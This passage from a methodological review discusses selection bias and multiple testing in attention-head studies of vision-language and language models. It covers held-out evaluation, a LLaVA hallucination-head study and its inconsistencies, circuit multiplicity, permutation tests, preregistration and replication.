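1. patched all 1,152 heads one at a time on 200 image pairs and ranked them;
2. patched the top K heads together on another 100 pairs, with K set to 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, and chose the best K;
3. reported the result on 500 further pairs, together with the result for the same number of random heads from the same layers.

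The researchers did not use the 500 held-out pairs to choose the heads or K, so the binding heads' result of 85.9 per cent needs no correction for trying eight values of K. Its standard error is about 1.6 points. With only 100 pairs for the second step, they may have picked a K that is slightly too high or too low, but this would lower the final result.

Ranking the heads takes 230,400 patched runs, and choosing K takes another 800. Testing the chosen heads and one random set on 500 new pairs adds 1,000 runs, an increase of less than half a per cent. Making the new pairs takes almost no effort, because a program draws the strips.

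However, all 800 pairs come from the same program, so the held-out result shows that the heads work on new strips of the same kind, but not whether they work on photographs. If researchers change the experiment after seeing the held-out results and reuse the same 500 pairs, those pairs no longer count as held out.

### Heads linked to hallucinated objects

Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, looked for heads that make LLaVA-1.5-7B mention objects that aren't in the image. They had the model describe 200 photographs from COCO. To make a shortlist, they ranked its 1,024 heads by how much less they attended to the image around mentions of hallucinated objects than around mentions of real ones. They then removed heads one at a time, including some from outside the shortlist, and measured how the probability of the hallucinated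 words changed. They kept the 32 heads with the largest effect.

The researchers trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of additions to the weights of the heads on this list, to raise the probability of COCO's own captions relative to the model's hallucinated ones. They also added a controller that lowers the logits of object words by at most 0.8 when less than 8 per cent of the 32 heads' combined attention goes to the image.

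On 400 held-out photographs, the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object fell from 37.0 to 23.0 per cent, and the share of object mentions that were hallucinated fell from 15.6 to 9.6 per cent. To test whether chance could explain these drops, Sandhu and colleagues took the difference between the two methods on each image and flipped its sign at random, repeating this 10,000 times. If the intervention did nothing, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The random flips almost never produced an average difference as large as the observed one (p = 0.0001 for both measures).

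They report six such tests, for three versions of the method on two measures each. A strict correction for six tests would require p to be below 0.05/6, or 0.0083. The adapter meets this threshold with and without the controller, but the controller alone does not (p = 0.029 and p = 0.21).

Even if Sandhu and colleagues had picked the best parameters after seeing the results, they could have lowered the share of descriptions with a hallucination by only about two percentage points. That share stayed between 24 and 26 per cent when they varied the controller's threshold from 4 to 12 per cent, and using 16 heads instead of 32 made almost no difference.

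The comparison with random heads is a bigger problem. On a separate set of 200 images, 10.0 per cent of descriptions contained a hallucination with the adapter for the selected heads, compared with 40.0 per cent with an adapter for random heads from the same layers. A single random set can't show how unusual the selected heads are. The 10.0 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the main test, where 26.5 per cent of descriptions contained a hallucination with the same kind of adapter, also without the controller. The difference is about 5.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 200 images don't seem to be easier, since the unmodified model did about as badly on them as the random adapter. Sandhu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

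The size of the improvement also depends on the length limit for the descriptions. In the main test, the unmodified model reportedly wrote without a limit and averaged 61 words, but it wrote 84 words with a limit of 128 tokens. The other versions' main results exactly match their results with an 80-token limit, so that limit probably applied to all the models in the main test. The table shows how much the full method reduced each measure.

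| Token limit | Descriptions with a hallucination | Hallucinated share of object mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | −23% | −15% |
| 80 | −37% | −31% |
| 128 | −58% | −49% |

A researcher who picked one cell could report anything from 15 to 58 per cent. Sandhu and colleagues publish every cell. They also report that the method roughly halves the length of the descriptions and lowers the share of real objects mentioned from 78 to 70 per cent, so much of the improvement could come from shorter descriptions that mention fewer objects.

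The figures are also inconsistent. Under greedy decoding, raising the token limit can only add words to a description, so the share of descriptions with a hallucination can't fall. But with the adapter alone, it falls from 26.5 per cent at 80 tokens to 22.3 per cent at 128. Either the models with the adapter did not use greedy decoding, or the rows come from different versions of the adapter. The claim that the benefit grows with length depends on comparing these rows.

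### How far a conclusion can move

Most studies vary one or two choices at a time. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven at once, including the replacement value, the metric and the threshold, using GPT-2 small and the name task from earlier. Each combination of settings could produce a circuit, a set of connections between heads and MLPs that supposedly carries out the task. Mahale then reduced each circuit to a short statement of its size and whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers.

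Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement was that the task is done mainly in the early layers, and the second most common was that it is done mainly in the late ones. Fixing the metric reduced the disagreement to 59.4 per cent, a larger reduction than from fixing any of the other six choices. Changing which prompts the sample contained made almost no difference.

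Circuit size mattered even more. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, the disagreement fell to 27.1 per cent. Size plays a similar role to K in a head study, so two studies that use different values of K may disagree about where a task happens even if they rank the heads similarly.

The 73.2 per cent is not a general error rate. Many of the combinations may be worse than those a careful researcher would choose. About half of the surviving combinations use the same metric, because the rule for selecting circuits rejected most combinations that used other metrics. Among circuits of the same size, real ones also agreed with each other more often than random ones did.

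In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders had earlier tested how well published circuits reproduce the full model's behaviour. They found that small, reasonable changes to the ablation often shifted the scores significantly. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues replaced such scores with formal tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. Circuits built into a model by hand passed, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

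All of this work is on language models. Experiments on vision-language models involve further choices, such as the images, the image resolution and often a judge model, so there is little reason to expect their results to be more stable.

### Remedies and their costs

Splitting the data is the most direct remedy and, with artificial images, also the easiest. When images are scarce, it makes the accuracy estimate noticeably less precise. With the 180 photorealistic images that Che and colleagues used, setting aside 60 to choose heads and K would raise the standard error of an accuracy of 80 per cent from 3.0 to 3.7 percentage points. An experimenter could instead divide the images into five parts, choose on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until every image has been used for testing. This uses all the data, but it requires ranking the heads five times, and the five head sets may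 differ. The average result then describes the method of choosing heads rather than any one set.

Publishing the whole curve of results against K takes almost no extra work. It shows readers whether a result holds over a wide range of K or only at one point, and it would have made clear which values Shanbhag and colleagues tried. The highest point on the curve may still be partly due to luck, so a result for a K fixed in advance is still useful.

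When there are hundreds of heads to test, a permutation test on the maximum can account for all of them at once. Let $d_{hi}$ be the effect of removing head *h* on image *i*. The experimenter gives each image a random sign $s_i$ of +1 or −1, the same for all heads, and computes

$$T = \max_h \; \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} s_i\, d_{hi}}{\mathrm{SE}_h}$$

where $\mathrm{SE}_h$ is the standard error of that head's average effect, recalculated after the signs change. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how large the best of all the heads tends to look when there is no real effect. Only heads whose actual value exceeds 95 per cent of these maxima make the list. The test assumes that a useless head is as likely to help as to harm by any given amount. Using the same signs for all heads preserves the similarities between heads that share keys and values, which a simple division by 784 would ignore.

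This test needs no new runs of the model, because the experimenter has already recorded the effects. But it is strict, so heads with small but real effects will often fail it. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), an overview of open problems in statistics, calls for such methods for studies that screen thousands of neurons.

The same idea works for K, with random head sets in place of random signs. The experimenter draws many random rankings of the heads, runs the whole sweep for each one and records its best score. This requires new runs. With 99 random rankings, the gaze-head sweep would need about 2.4 million more answers, each with a verdict from the judge model, so the experimenter would have to use fewer strips.

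Preregistration means publishing the plan before the main experiment. Mahale fixed the settings, the statements and the criteria for success in advance, wrote an abstract for each possible outcome and logged every deviation with its date. When the error estimates for some results were unusable, Mahale reported those results without them rather than devise a better method after the fact.

A parameter chosen in advance can still be a poor choice. In one planned test, Mahale checked whether the statements differ more than the circuits' actual behaviour does. Mahale reports that the test succeeded by a wide margin overall, but that the difference fell short of the planned threshold in six of the ten groups of equal-sized circuits. A head study would benefit from a pilot on other images first, so that researchers don't commit to a threshold that no head can reach.

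Replication tests the most, because a second team uses new images and makes its own decisions about everything the first team took for granted. It also takes the most work of any remedy, and its value depends on both teams reporting how much their results vary. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) that single, unstable estimates can create unjustified confidence in claims about a model's mechanisms.

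### When a late choice does no harm

Some choices can only be made after seeing the data. When Gandikota and Bau squeezed the comic strips into a square so that LLaVA-1.5 would receive all six panels, the success rate with 100 heads rose from 17.8 to 24.7 per cent. They made this choice post hoc and it improved the result, but it would have been just as justified if the result had got worse, because the model can't describe panels it doesn't receive.

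A late choice may also be harmless if it is based on something unrelated to what the study measures. *Alpha/beta power decreases track the fidelity of stimulus-specific information*, a brain-imaging study, selected regions using one signal and then tested how that signal related to another. It defends this with evidence, though only moderate, that the second signal did not carry the information used for the selection. In a study of attention heads, an experimenter might choose heads by their attention on a set of images, then use the same images to test the effect of removing those heads. It is hard to show that chance variation in the attention is unrelated to chance variation in the removal effect, and testing on new images is usually easier.

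Sometimes researchers can skip the selection. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of memory, analysed the whole brain instead of only the regions that had been most active. Most of those regions were not part of the networks it found. Researchers studying attention heads can similarly report the effects of all 784, with their standard errors, and let readers choose the cut-off.

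Exploring the data freely is also legitimate if the report says that the analysis was exploratory. The 43 counting heads are a useful list of candidates, whatever led to the threshold of 0.05. Another team could patch all 43 at once on new dot images and compare the result with 99 random sets of heads from the same layers. The original threshold could not bias that test, because nobody would choose anything after seeing the new results.
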